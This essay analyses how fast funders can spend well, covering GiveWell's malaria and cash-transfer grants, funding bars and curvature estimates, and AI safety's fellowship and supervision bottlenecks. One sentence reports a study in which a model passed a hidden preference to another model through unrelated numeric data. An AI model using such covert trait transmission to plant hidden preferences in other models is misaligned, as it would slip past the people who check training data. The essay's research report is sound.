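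Actual grants do not neatly follow the gradual decline in cost-effectiveness that all this suggests. The DRC grant is almost three times as large as the $96 million grant from December 2024, yet GiveWell estimates its value at 16x, compared with 14x for the earlier one. A large gap had appeared in a country with very high malaria mortality, and the 16x is an average that includes less cost-effective provinces. The estimate for Chad's seasonal medicine programme rose even more, because GiveWell revised its model. GiveWell decided to withdraw in 2023, when it judged the programme to be below its bar, but after the 2024 revision it now rates the expansion at 16x.

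### What limits the speed of expansion

A programme with plenty of room for more funding over five years may be able to use little of it this month. Rainy-season campaigns usually begin in June or July, after preparation in April and May. When the US government froze its aid in early 2025, GiveWell quickly put about $3.2 million into preparations in six countries to protect campaigns for about 4.5 million children. Local partners had warned that they would lose key staff without immediate funding.

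Chad missed a year of expansion for the same reason. GiveWell told Malaria Consortium in September 2024 that it was willing to fund work in Chad again. Malaria Consortium decided it had time to prepare only 10 districts for the 2025 season, all of which it already served, according to its *Grant request* (2025). The 31 new districts had to wait until 2026.

Net campaigns depend less on the season but still have long lead times. Ordering takes months, and factories cannot always supply the preferred type. For Chad's 2026 campaign, AMF wanted only nets treated with chlorfenapyr, a newer insecticide, but expected that it might have to accept some of another type because manufacturing was limited. Earlier campaigns in the DRC ran late because the government lacked the money at the start to plan the full cycle. Committing $276 million in advance should help with that, but delays are still common.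 When GiveWell made its 2024 grant, it gave each of four campaigns a 40% to 60% chance of starting within three months of the planned date.

The capacity of governments and their partners may be the hardest limit to overcome with more money. The DRC plan has 31 campaigns in three years, up from 21 in the previous funding cycle, and the national malaria programme has to coordinate all of them. GiveWell worries that this could lower the quality of the campaigns or take staff away from other malaria work. It will release the $54 million for second campaigns only if the national programme, SANRU and the Global Fund agree that the plan is feasible. Fighting may also force the cancellation of one or two campaigns in the east.

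The charities also need to grow. AMF has long bought nets, but when GiveWell approved the grant it had not yet managed a distribution itself and was still planning its first ones, in Ituri and in Sokoto, Nigeria. In Chad, Malaria Consortium had begun to shrink its local team after GiveWell decided to leave. GiveWell now thinks the expansion there will need closer oversight than the seasonal medicine programmes elsewhere, although Malaria Consortium does not expect to hire many people. A returns curve based on annual spending therefore leaves out the disruption of stopping and restarting a programme.

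These obstacles slow health programmes by months or a few years. They also affect the funder. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving had just committed $175 million for GiveWell to spend in 2026, but it expected operational constraints to prevent GiveWell from spending it all.

### Current funding gaps

In November 2025 the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) reported an immediate gap of $462 million for distributions in 2027 to 2029. By March 2026 it put the immediate gap at $240 million and expected to need another $75 million within six months and $100 million within a year, for a total of $415 million. The later DRC grant must have filled much of this, but *givewell just announced the biggest grant in its history* argues that AMF can still use more money well because the grant covers only one country for three years.

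In late 2025, Malaria Consortium sought $49 million to maintain its programmes for another year and a further $49 million to expand them. Those figures include vaccination and other work. For seasonal malaria medicine alone, Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the charity's room for more funding at $100 million to $200 million a year. Some of that could go to Chad, where 84 of the 135 districts suitable for the medicine had no funding before the latest grant, and 53 still have none from the sources that Malaria Consortium had confirmed.

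Some of this may not meet a funder's bar, and the totals vary with multi-year funding cycles. GiveWell directed $302 million to its top charities in 2024 and $125 million in 2025. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* attributes the drop to the charities' needs that year, not to any loss of confidence in them.

GiveWell expects room for more funding to grow. From 2027 to 2032 it aims to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria, or more than $400 million a year, and possibly several times that. It says the total will depend on its funds, how far good programmes can expand and whether governments want them. It is exploring partnerships with the Global Fund and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, that could support many programmes in many countries at once. At that scale, working only through AMF and Malaria Consortium might be too slow.

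### Cash transfers as a floor

If a funder ran out of good health programmes, it could still give money directly to very poor people. This option limits how far returns fall as spending grows, because nobody has to fund a programme worse than cash transfers while those transfers can absorb more money. For this reason, Open Philanthropy, then part of GiveWell, used cash as its minimum standard in 2015. It expected to be able to give away very large sums this way at any time in the next couple of decades.

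GiveDirectly's main programme gives each household about $1,000, once, with no conditions. Staff hold a village meeting, register households and send the money in two parts by mobile phone. Recipients without a phone can get one and have the cost deducted from the transfer. The programme needs mobile coverage and the government's permission, but it doesn't need to buy medicine or run in a particular season.

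GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) raised the estimate for cash transfers to 3x to 4x. It covers five countries, with individual estimates ranging from 2.6x to 3.8x. The table lists these with the number of households in extreme poverty and the number that GiveDirectly had reached with large one-off transfers, both from GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024).

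| Country | Value of cash transfers | Households in extreme poverty | Households reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 3.8x | 3.2 million | 79,000 |
| Mozambique | 3.7x | 5.7 million | 5,000 |
| Rwanda | 3.3x | 1.7 million | 120,000 |
| Uganda | 2.8x | 4.2 million | 79,000 |
| Kenya | 2.6x | 3.8 million | 123,000 |

GiveDirectly has reached at most about 2% of the 18.6 million extremely poor households in these countries. Reaching the rest once would cost about $22 billion, at roughly $1,200 per household including overhead. Malawi and Mozambique alone could absorb more than $10 billion at 3.7x or better.

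GiveDirectly says it could deliver more than $5 billion a year, according to the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that measures effects on wellbeing. By comparison, the households in the table have received roughly $400 million in total since the programme began in Kenya in 2011.

The largest reason for GiveWell's higher estimate is the effect on people who receive no cash. A farmer who gets a transfer may pay a local miller to grind more grain, and the miller may then buy more eggs. Egger and colleagues studied cash transfers to 10,500 households in western Kenya and found that each dollar produced about $2.50 of local economic activity, while prices rose by only 0.1%. Four other studies of GiveDirectly's transfers had found no benefit to neighbours or a slight harm. GiveWell therefore counted the gain to neighbours as 60% to 70% of the gain to recipients, far below the roughly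 180% that the Kenyan result implies.

GiveWell also found that recipients outside Kenya were poorer than it had assumed and that the gains lasted longer. It gave some weight to an early finding that transfers cut deaths among children under five by 46%, but halved the figure because the result was preliminary and surprisingly large. Even with the full 46% reduction, cash transfers would cost about $100,000 per life saved, compared with $3,000 to $5,500 for GiveWell's top charities. Most of the value of cash transfers comes from higher consumption.

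The floor is therefore uncertain, and it probably drops slightly as spending grows. If transfers spread to remote areas where local businesses could not produce more, prices might rise and leave the neighbours worse off. A funder that started in the poorest places would also move on to less poor ones. But two of GiveWell's assumptions may be too cautious. The estimates would rise to about 4x to 6x if GiveWell took the Kenyan result for neighbours at face value, or if it accepted early data in which recipients' gains hardly faded over five to seven years.

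On current estimates, with a curvature of 0.375, spending would have to grow about fivefold for the value of GiveWell's last dollar to fall from its current bar of 6x to the floor of 3.3x set by cash in Rwanda. If cash turned out to be worth 6x, it would already meet the bar, and GiveWell's room for more funding would grow by billions of dollars even if no one found a new health programme.

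## What GiveWell's funding bar shows about health spending

According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell sets its bar at a level where it expects to be able to fund every opportunity it finds above the bar. The bar is therefore a rough estimate of what GiveWell's last dollar achieves. Pairing the bar with the total granted in the same year gives one point on the health returns curve, and two such points give an estimate of the curvature. But GiveWell chooses the bar in advance, from forecasts of donations and opportunities, and both have changed a great deal since 2021.

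### The bar from 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy allocated $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2021, up from $100 million in 2020, and tentatively planned to allocate $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. Berger wrote that it also lowered its bar for these grants by about 20%, which fits with GiveWell's new interest at the time in programmes between 8x and 10x. GiveWell hoped to find about $1 billion of good grants a year by 2025.

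Under this plan, Open Philanthropy fixed the amount of money and let the bar vary. If GiveWell had found $5 billion of opportunities a year instead of $500 million, Open Philanthropy would still have given $500 million at first. It would have taken this as a sign that its own staff would also find more good grants, and that the bar should perhaps rise. A high bar can therefore mean that money is short or that good opportunities are plentiful.

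GiveDirectly criticised GiveWell for carrying about $110 million into 2022. It argued that GiveWell should have used the money at once, in effect lowering its bar to 1x, the value GiveWell then assigned to cash transfers. GiveWell now rates those transfers at 3x to 4x, so waiting gave up more benefit than it appeared to in 2021.

After the stock market fell, Open Philanthropy gave $350 million in 2022 instead of the planned $500 million, and raised its bar for health and wellbeing to between 1,100x and 1,200x on its own scale. It still gave more than in 2021, and Berger and Favaloro report Berger's guess that GiveWell's marginal recommendation would do about 20% more good than a year earlier. GiveWell had found many more good programmes than expected, which shifted the curve of diminishing returns outwards. Along a fixed curve, more spending would have lowered the value of the last dollar.

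In 2023 Open Philanthropy cut its support to $100 million a year for three years and raised its bar to slightly over 2,000x. Berger and Oehlsen gave several reasons. Assets were about a third below their end-2021 level, global catastrophic risks were taking a larger share of the budget, and new programmes in areas such as South Asian air quality had given Open Philanthropy more high-return grants of its own to make. Both organisations still expected GiveWell's last dollar to achieve at least as much as in earlier years, so the cut did not mean that GiveWell's opportunities had become worse.

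GiveWell set its funding bar at 8x in November 2025 and a month later had no plans to change it again (GiveWell, 2025). Early in 2026, it aimed to grant $500 million or more that year (GiveWell, 2026). By May it had lowered the bar to 6x, and by July it expected grants to approach or exceed $1 billion.

GiveWell has published two totals for 2025. The first, $418 million, is the value of the grants it approved between February 2025 and January 2026. The second, $427 million, also includes donations that people made to particular top charities on its recommendation, according to its annual metrics. Both totals count a multi-year grant in full in the year GiveWell commits it, and some of the money depends on conditions that the recipients may not meet. The choice of total affects the growth rate more than the level, since approved grants grew by more than 20% from 2024 to 2025 while the wider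 total grew by only 8%.

### The July 2026 decision

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed over the previous decade. At the same time it lowered its own bar for health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. Coefficient Giving called the increase a "one-off surge" and made it mainly because it expected much more philanthropic money to arrive in later years.

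Coefficient chose GiveWell's recommendations for this money mainly to bring its funding bar and GiveWell's closer together. Coefficient estimates that its own bar of 1,000x is about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell's bar was 6x. By that estimate, the last dollar Coefficient spent on its other health and wellbeing work did about three quarters as much good as GiveWell's last dollar. If GiveWell doesn't lower its bar further, Coefficient says it will consider raising its own or moving more money to GiveWell. It also chose GiveWell's recommendations because it could give a large sum without hiring many people to spend it.

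The surge extends beyond 2026. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's general grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria across 2027 and 2028. With the 2026 allocation, the total is $4.5 billion over three years.

But Coefficient has committed far more than it has spent. By 30 November it had funded 30 GiveWell recommendations in 2026, worth about $373 million. Even if all of that came out of the 2026 allocation, more than $600 million remained with two months left in GiveWell's grant year.

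### How reliable is the conversion?

The comparison between 6x and 4.5x depends on the conversion rate between the two scales, most of which can be calculated from two figures. At GiveWell's benchmark, doubling a poor person's consumption costs about $330. On Coefficient's logarithmic scale, doubling anyone's income is worth 0.69 times $50,000, or about $34,700. Dividing $34,700 by $330 makes 1x on GiveWell's scale worth about 105x on Coefficient's.

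Coefficient then raises the rate by about 19%, because it gives health 25% more weight than GiveWell does and estimates that health accounts for 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants. It also multiplies the rate by 1.6 to account for differences in how the two staffs judge evidence. Each 1x on GiveWell's scale therefore equals about 200x on Coefficient's, and a 9x programme equals about 1,800x. This is close to the 2,000x that Coefficient uses, and rounding in the cost of the benchmark explains most of the gap.

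The factor of 1.6 is the weakest part. Coefficient Giving calls it a "fudge factor". When staff at the two organisations scored each other's grants, Coefficient's estimates were 1.11 times GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants and about three times GiveWell's for Coefficient's own grants. GiveWell is more sceptical about whether a policy campaign will succeed and how long its effects will last.

The factor is therefore 1.11 under Coefficient's framework and 3 under GiveWell's. The table applies each factor to Coefficient's new bar. The conversions in the first and last rows are simple arithmetic on the published figures, and neither organisation has endorsed them.

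| Whose judgement | Factor | Coefficient's 1,000x bar on GiveWell's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's alone | 1.11 | 6.5x |
| Equal weight | 1.6 | 4.5x |
| GiveWell's alone | 3 | 2.4x |

By Coefficient's judgement, its bar is slightly higher than GiveWell's 6x, and it has no reason to move more money. By GiveWell's judgement, Coefficient's least effective health and wellbeing grants do less good than cash transfers. The bar also depends on how "equal weight" is interpreted. The harmonic mean of 1.11 and 3 gives the published 1.6, but a simple average gives about 2.1, which would put the bar at 3.5x.

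The factor is also unstable. In a similar exercise in 2022, the disagreement over Coefficient's grants was only a factor of 1.27, and the combined factor was 1.18. The 2025 exercise used different researchers and different grants, so Coefficient finds it hard to say what drove the change, though it now thinks the earlier figure was too low. Together with a higher estimate of the share of benefits that come from health, the new factor made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better on Coefficient's scale.

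That revision affected Open Philanthropy's funding for GiveWell. In 2023, Open Philanthropy thought GiveWell's last dollar might achieve up to 30% less than its own, and warned that its three-year commitment might be its last large one. By December 2025 it considered the two roughly equal and renewed its support. GiveWell had also raised less from other donors than expected, $307 million in 2024 instead of a projected $421 million, which left it with better unfunded opportunities. But Coefficient describes this as the less important reason, since most of the apparent improvement in GiveWell's grants came from a new exchange rate.

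### Why Coefficient expects GiveWell's curve to be flatter

Coefficient's support for GiveWell has moved much more than its bar has.

| Decision | Support per year | Coefficient's bar |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $350 million | 1,100x to 1,200x |
| October 2023 | $100 million | slightly over 2,000x |
| December 2025 | $175 million | about 2,000x |
| July 2026 | $1 billion | about 1,000x |

Annual support fell by about 70% when the bar nearly doubled in 2023, and rose almost sixfold when the bar halved in 2026. A funder should expect such swings if many of the grants in a category lie close to its bar. In a hypothetical example from Berger and Favaloro, raising the bar from 950x to 1,050x rules out a large share of grants if all of them have a cost-effectiveness of around 1,000x, but none if most are far above or far below 1,000x.

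Berger and Oehlsen put GiveWell in the first group partly because delivering goods is easier to scale than research or advocacy. They add that the difference would remain even if both organisations faced the same list of opportunities, because GiveWell's other donors already pay for many of its best grants. Coefficient's money therefore starts further down the list, where the curve is flatter.

Other donors' giving flattens the curve only for Coefficient and does not make health delivery as a whole more scalable. This effect weakens as Coefficient's share grows. At $100 million a year, Coefficient supplied about a quarter of what GiveWell raised in 2024. At $1 billion a year, it would supply most of the money, and a further increase would raise GiveWell's total by nearly the same proportion.

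GiveWell and Coefficient also use the bar differently. GiveWell comes close to ranking grants in a single list and funding them in order until the money runs out. Coefficient mostly gives each programme a budget and lets specialists choose grants within it. In 2023 it had already promised the staff running its own health and wellbeing programmes about three quarters of its planned 2024 spending on those programmes. A change in the bar therefore affects new programmes first and existing ones slowly, so Coefficient's own spending may understate how sensitive the underlying opportunities are to the bar.

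### Two estimates of curvature

The fall in GiveWell's bar from 8x to 6x makes it possible to estimate η for health grants. Neither of the following estimates comes from GiveWell. Both apply the isoelastic formula to its published figures, using

η = ln(old bar ÷ new bar) ÷ ln(new spending ÷ old spending)

The numerator is ln(8/6), or about 0.29, in both cases. The estimates differ in what they compare.

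| Comparison | Spending at 8x | Spending at 6x | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 with 2026 | $418 million | $1 billion | about 0.33 |
| 2026 without and with the lower bar | $910 million | $1 billion | about 3 |

The first estimate assumes that the lower bar caused the whole increase in grants. It is close to the 0.375 that Open Philanthropy used in 2021, and it hardly changes if we start from the $427 million total. The second uses GiveWell's estimate that the lower bar may lead to around $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made. Without those grants, a total of $1 billion for the year would have been $910 million.

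An η of 3 makes the curve very steep, so a 10% rise in spending lowers the value of the last dollar by a quarter. If η were 0.375, cutting the bar from 8x to 6x should have more than doubled the qualifying grants, from $910 million to almost $2 billion, but GiveWell expected the cut to add about 10%.

Most of the difference between the estimates comes from a shift in the curve. Grants are set to grow by about $580 million, and the lower bar accounts for only about 15% of that. The rest comes from grants at 8x or better, which GiveWell could make because it had more researchers, more money and more places to look. Anyone who used the first estimate to forecast the effect of lowering the bar alone would expect far too many new grants.

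The second estimate probably overstates how steep the curve is in the long run. GiveWell lowered the bar in May, three months into its grant year, and its staff need time to find and investigate programmes between 6x and 8x that they would previously have ignored. The $90 million covers only the first nine months. At the same rate, the full-year figure would be $120 million and η would be about 2.3, still far above 0.33.

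Other changes between 2025 and 2026 distort the first estimate:

- A few very large grants can dominate a year's total. The DRC net grant alone is $276 million and pays for campaigns in 2027 to 2029. Counting only a third of it in 2026 would raise the first estimate to about 0.43, although GiveWell's 2025 total contains multi-year grants too. Gavi has also announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for malaria vaccines.
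- GiveWell's budget limited its 2025 total. It began that year with $413 million available, which covered nearly all the grants it approved, and then raised $616 million during the year. It prefers to have the money for a year's grants in hand before the year starts, so some of the growth in 2026 reflects donations from 2025.
- Cuts to foreign aid left gaps in good programmes. Grants that directly responded to the cuts came to $53 million in 2025 and about $50 million in the first half of 2026, but the cuts also affected many other programmes that GiveWell funds.
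- GiveWell revises its models, as it did for seasonal malaria medicine in Chad, and a revision can move a programme across the bar when nothing has changed on the ground.

A rougher check uses only the 2025 grants. GiveWell estimates that they averaged about 16x, twice the bar. On an isoelastic curve, an average of twice the marginal value implies an η of 0.5. This check avoids comparing different years, but it relies heavily on the estimates for the best grants. GiveWell says it designs its models mainly to decide whether a programme clears the bar, not to distinguish between programmes well above it.

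η determines how far GiveWell's bar would fall as its spending grows. GiveWell expects to grant more than $1 billion outside malaria in 2027, according to its *Looking Ahead to the Next Generation of Malaria Tools* and other autumn posts. If it also spends half of Coefficient's two-year malaria commitment, its total will be about twice that of 2026. Doubling its spending would lower the value of its last dollar from 6x to about 4.6x if η is 0.375, almost exactly Coefficient's own bar. If η is 3, the value would fall below 1x, and GiveWell would do better to give the extra money away as cash.

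GiveWell is much more optimistic than the steep curve implies. With enough funding, it could spend at least $9 billion on malaria and over $20 billion on other health and development programmes over six years, according to GiveWell's *$3.5 Billion in New Commitments from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures*. That is nearly $5 billion a year, about five times the 2026 total. Even on the flatter curve, spending five times as much would lower the value of the last dollar to about 3.3x, roughly that of cash transfers. To spend that much at 6x, GiveWell would have to keep finding new programmes as it did in 2026. Its record gives some reason for caution. In 2021 it hoped to reach $1 billion a year by 2025, but it committed less than half of that.

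### GiveWell's own shortage of staff

Finding programmes to fund takes staff, and GiveWell's research team grew from 38 to 79 in the two years to July 2026. GiveWell (2026) put it at 85 by September. Annual grants grew slightly faster than the team. GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024, about $10 million for each of 38 researchers, and $1 billion in 2026 would be about $13 million for each of 79. At the 2024 rate per researcher, the larger team would have directed about $825 million, which is roughly 70% of the way from $397 million to $1 billion. This doesn't prove that hiring caused the growth in grants, because GiveWell was also hiring in anticipation of more money.

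In 2025 GiveWell opened more than 200 formal investigations, which took tens of thousands of hours, and approved 131 grants. GiveWell calculates that the 15 people on its malaria team together spend over 20,000 hours a year on research. The team expects to direct nearly three times as much money in 2026 as in 2025. Based on malaria's share of 2025 funding, that would be almost $500 million, or roughly $24,000 per hour of research.

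GiveWell nearly tripled its senior research staff over the four years to December 2025, while the whole team slightly more than doubled. It credits experienced researchers, who know their subjects and the organisations that work on them, with finding good grants faster. Its vaccination team, for example, used to assess proposals for particular programmes. It now studies why children miss vaccines and can look for programmes that address the causes.

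A lack of money for salaries does not explain the shortage. In 2025 GiveWell raised $199 million in unrestricted donations, which it may use for its own costs, and its operating expenses were $23 million. It grants out any unrestricted money beyond what it thinks it can use productively itself. Health grantmaking therefore has some of the same problem as AI safety, because a team of experienced investigators grows more slowly than a budget can.

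The limit has proved looser than Coefficient expected in December 2025, when it doubted that GiveWell could spend all of the $175 million set aside for 2026. By November 2026, Coefficient had funded more than twice that amount in grants recommended by GiveWell. Large grants helped GiveWell exceed that expectation. The DRC net grant required an unusually thorough investigation, but it moved more money than 80 grants of the average 2025 size, about $3 million each. Coefficient took only part of its share of that grant from the 2026 allocation.

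Both organisations are now trying to spend more without relying on GiveWell's researchers to vet all of it programme by programme. GiveWell's new partnership with the Global Fund, the Malaria Impact Accelerator, will use the Global Fund's existing relationships with national malaria programmes. It will focus on fewer countries than the Global Fund's usual allocations do, and on ones with more malaria. Every programme must still clear GiveWell's bar. Reid hopes future donors will also use the partnership to give much larger sums.

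Coefficient is also paying people to start new grantmaking funds in health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers early-stage funds $200,000 to $10 million over up to two years, and funds that are ready to grow $10 million to $50 million or more over up to three years. Coefficient expects to support at least ten early-stage funds and three that are ready to grow. When choosing among applicants, it will also consider each fund's potential to attract $100 million or more from other donors over the next several years and spend it cost-effectively.

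## How AI safety trains and supervises new researchers

GiveWell needs experienced researchers to choose its grants, but the grants mostly pay for supplies and routine delivery work. Many AI safety grants pay for research, so a shortage of experienced people limits both the research and the choice of what to fund. Newcomers usually start with a fellowship of about three months, in which they carry out a project under an experienced mentor. They then compete for jobs and need several more years before they can supervise anyone else. Money can expand the fellowships quickly but has less effect on the later stages.

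### Getting into a fellowship

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The total may count some people twice, because some fellows go from one programme to the next instead of taking a job. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls this "fellowship hopping".

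MATS, a nonprofit that runs one of the best-known AI safety fellowships, had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. A first screening by a language model removed about a tenth of them. Language models then scored the rest, mainly on research and technical skills, and 804 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126 of those, or 5.7% of all applicants, and put the other 63 on a waiting list. These figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), part of an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data.

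Applications are a poor guide to who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares application data with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows in three earlier cohorts, using samples of 55 to 67 people. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in, but MATS (2026) found almost no relation between those scores and mentors' ratings. These comparisons understate how well selection works, because mentors never rate the weakest applicants, who are rejected. But they suggest that choosing between two strong applicants is close to guesswork.

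More money could pay for more reviewers and for paid trial tasks, which might improve these choices. Applicants already do much of the work in the selection process. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours on a MATS application, 13 of them on questions for particular mentors, and not getting an offer.

Funding more fellowship places would not necessarily fill them. Żurek found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that their organizers would rather leave places empty than lower their standards.

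### The supervised project

A MATS fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and support from a research manager, according to MATS. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing come to about $3.2 million. Funders can expand this stage quickly. MATS grew from 15 participants to 175, according to the podcast BlueDot Stories, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year.

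Anthropic runs its own fellowship, where one group of fellows studied whether a language model can pass on a trait through unrelated data. They used a model that preferred owls to generate lists of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model also came to prefer owls, but only if both had started from the same base model. According to Anthropic, more than 80% of its first fellows produced papers, and more than 40% then joined the company full-time.

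Fellowships need many mentors. MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in summer 2026. Filan's *MATS mentor selection* reports that in an earlier cohort, the typical fellow shared a mentor with one other person. But mentors were not the only limit on MATS's size. When MATS chose mentors for a cohort of 80, it set the minimum rating partly according to how many fellows it wanted, so a larger programme could have used more of the people who offered to mentor. Mentoring someone for 12 weeks is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so the shortage of supervisors may be less severe for fellowships than for jobs.

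Few MATS fellows are ready to lead research when they finish. MATS reported that mentors in its winter 2023–24 programme assessed 56 fellows and thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job on an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding to continue their work. MATS reported that 61% of the fellows in one such extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months of MATS.

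### How many fellows stay in the field

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded organisations. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 78% of respondents were working on AI alignment or control. Only 72 people responded, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes, and those who have left the field were probably less likely to respond. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents worked on alignment or control, to about 90%, if all of them did.

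Even a reliable figure of 80% would not show how many people entered the field because of the fellowship. MATS selects people who already have strong skills and an interest in AI risk, and many of them might have entered the field without it. Other programmes are less prestigious and may place a smaller share of their fellows. Żurek doubts that much more than 80% of fellows across all the advanced programmes stay in the field, and sees several reasons the share might be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

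Alumni accounts suggest that MATS helps partly by making people easier to hire. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to respond. A stronger CV helps the fellow, but it adds little to the field if an equally good candidate would otherwise have got the job.

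### Hiring and the shortage of supervisors

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations including AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, concluded that AI safety organisations mainly lack senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own research direction and need little help from the start. They rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust, because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision time.

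A few larger organisations had room for more staff, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. AI companies also fill many jobs from within, because building safety measures into a product takes years of engineering experience and knowledge of the company's systems.

The interviews are useful evidence about how employers think, but they do not measure the size of the shortage. Teichman summarised impressions and did not count how many people held each view. Few interviewees worked in policy. MATS also has an interest in the result, since it trains researchers and was asking for donations when it published the findings. Żurek's similar conclusion rests largely on material from MATS, so it is not independent confirmation.

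Job advertisements give partial evidence of how much experience employers want. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* looked at 69 AI safety jobs and found few at entry level. Only 11 stated a minimum amount of experience, with a median of four years. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that employers often want people with many years or even decades of experience, and may not advertise those jobs publicly.

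Funding work trials can speed up hiring. Some interviewees suggested four-week trials, in which they could assess four to five times as many candidates as in a three-month fellowship, though the candidates would produce less research. Others wanted to observe people for longer, because three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Either approach could reduce the risk of a bad hire, but a new employee would still need a supervisor.

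The next stage is the slowest. A junior researcher has to develop what researchers call "research taste", the ability to judge which questions are worth studying, how large a project to attempt and when to abandon it. Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote in an older comment that producing a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors. Salaries and secure funding can keep people in the field while they learn, but they cannot replace the experience of running several projects. The junior jobs that provide this experience may become rarer. Many of Teichman's interviewees expected AI systems to take over much of the routine technical work within two to five years.

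### A model of how fast supervision can grow

Suppose each senior researcher supervises m juniors, who need T years before they can supervise others, and a share p of the juniors stay and become supervisors. If the juniors are spread evenly over the years of training, one in T of them finishes each year. The number of seniors then grows by at most

g = m·p/T

a year. With m = 3, T = 4 and p = 0.8, this gives 60%. The values are illustrative.

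Growth of 60% a year could not continue for long. Over four years, each senior trains three juniors, of whom 2.4 stay on average, so one senior becomes 3.4, which is growth of 36% a year. At 60% a year, one senior would become more than six. The rate is lower because the juniors who finish this year started four years ago, when there were fewer seniors to train them. In general, the steady annual growth rate is (1 + m·p)^(1/T) − 1. The table starts from the illustrative values and changes one at a time, except in the last row.

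| Values | Most growth in one year | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3, T = 4, p = 0.8 | 60% | 36% |
| m = 1 | 20% | 16% |
| m = 5 | 100% | 50% |
| T = 2 | 120% | 84% |
| T = 8 | 30% | 17% |
| p = 0.4 | 30% | 22% |
| m = 2, T = 6, p = 0.5 | 17% | 12% |

All three starting values may be too optimistic. MATS has little more than one fellow per mentor, although a senior researcher who manages staff full-time can probably supervise more. The four years in job advertisements are a requirement for being hired, so becoming a supervisor may take longer. The 80% of MATS alumni who work in AI safety include people who will never supervise research. With the more cautious values in the last row, steady growth drops to 12% a year.

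Training time (T) matters more than the simple formula implies. Halving T or doubling m raises the one-year maximum from 60% to 120%. But halving T raises steady growth to 84%, while doubling m raises it only to 55%, because people who finish sooner can start training others sooner. This favours recruiting people who have already managed research elsewhere and may need only a year or two to learn the field.

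The model leaves out experienced people who arrive from companies and universities, and seniors who leave or prefer to do their own research. A funder can also raise m by paying for research managers, who take over part of a supervisor's work. If these managers allowed each senior to supervise five juniors instead of three, steady growth would rise from 36% to 50%. Research managers don't need to be outstanding researchers, but Żurek found that they are especially hard to hire.

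In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications to MATS from mentors grow 2.2-fold a year and those from fellows 1.8-fold, but "deployed research talent" grows by only 25%. Kidd does not explain how MATS measures this last figure, which covers researchers at every level. Still, 25% is much closer to the model's steady rates than to 60%.

Funding has grown much faster than the number of senior researchers. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building are on track to almost triple in 2026. Even growing at 36% a year, the number of senior researchers would take about three and a half years to increase that much, and at 25% almost five.

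The model also gives a rough estimate of how many supervisors the fellowships require. A senior researcher who supervises three juniors for four years each can take on 0.75 new ones a year. If 80% of 2,000 fellows stayed in the field, they would use the full capacity of about 2,100 senior researchers. Żurek found no reliable count of how many people work in AI safety in 2026, so the size of the supervisor shortage is unknown.

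### Operations, founders and policy

Most AI safety fellowships train researchers. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Clay (2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships and found only three for people who did not want to do research.

Operations staff handle contracts, pay, recruitment and internal systems. Organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know AI safety. According to Żurek, candidates for senior posts such as head of operations tend to have either commitment to AI safety or experience, but not both. An organisation that cannot fill such a post may be unable to take on more researchers even if it has the money.

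Evidence on the operations shortage is thin. *AI safety is maturing* draws mainly on eight accounts from staff at AI safety organisations. In most, people got operations jobs through personal connections. One leader of a small research organisation did not consider hiring a major problem and had recently filled an operations post through a referral. Several others thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks. If so, paying to recruit outside the field could ease this shortage much faster than it could ease the shortage of research supervisors. But a commenter doubted that anyone could learn so quickly without a lot of individual mentoring.

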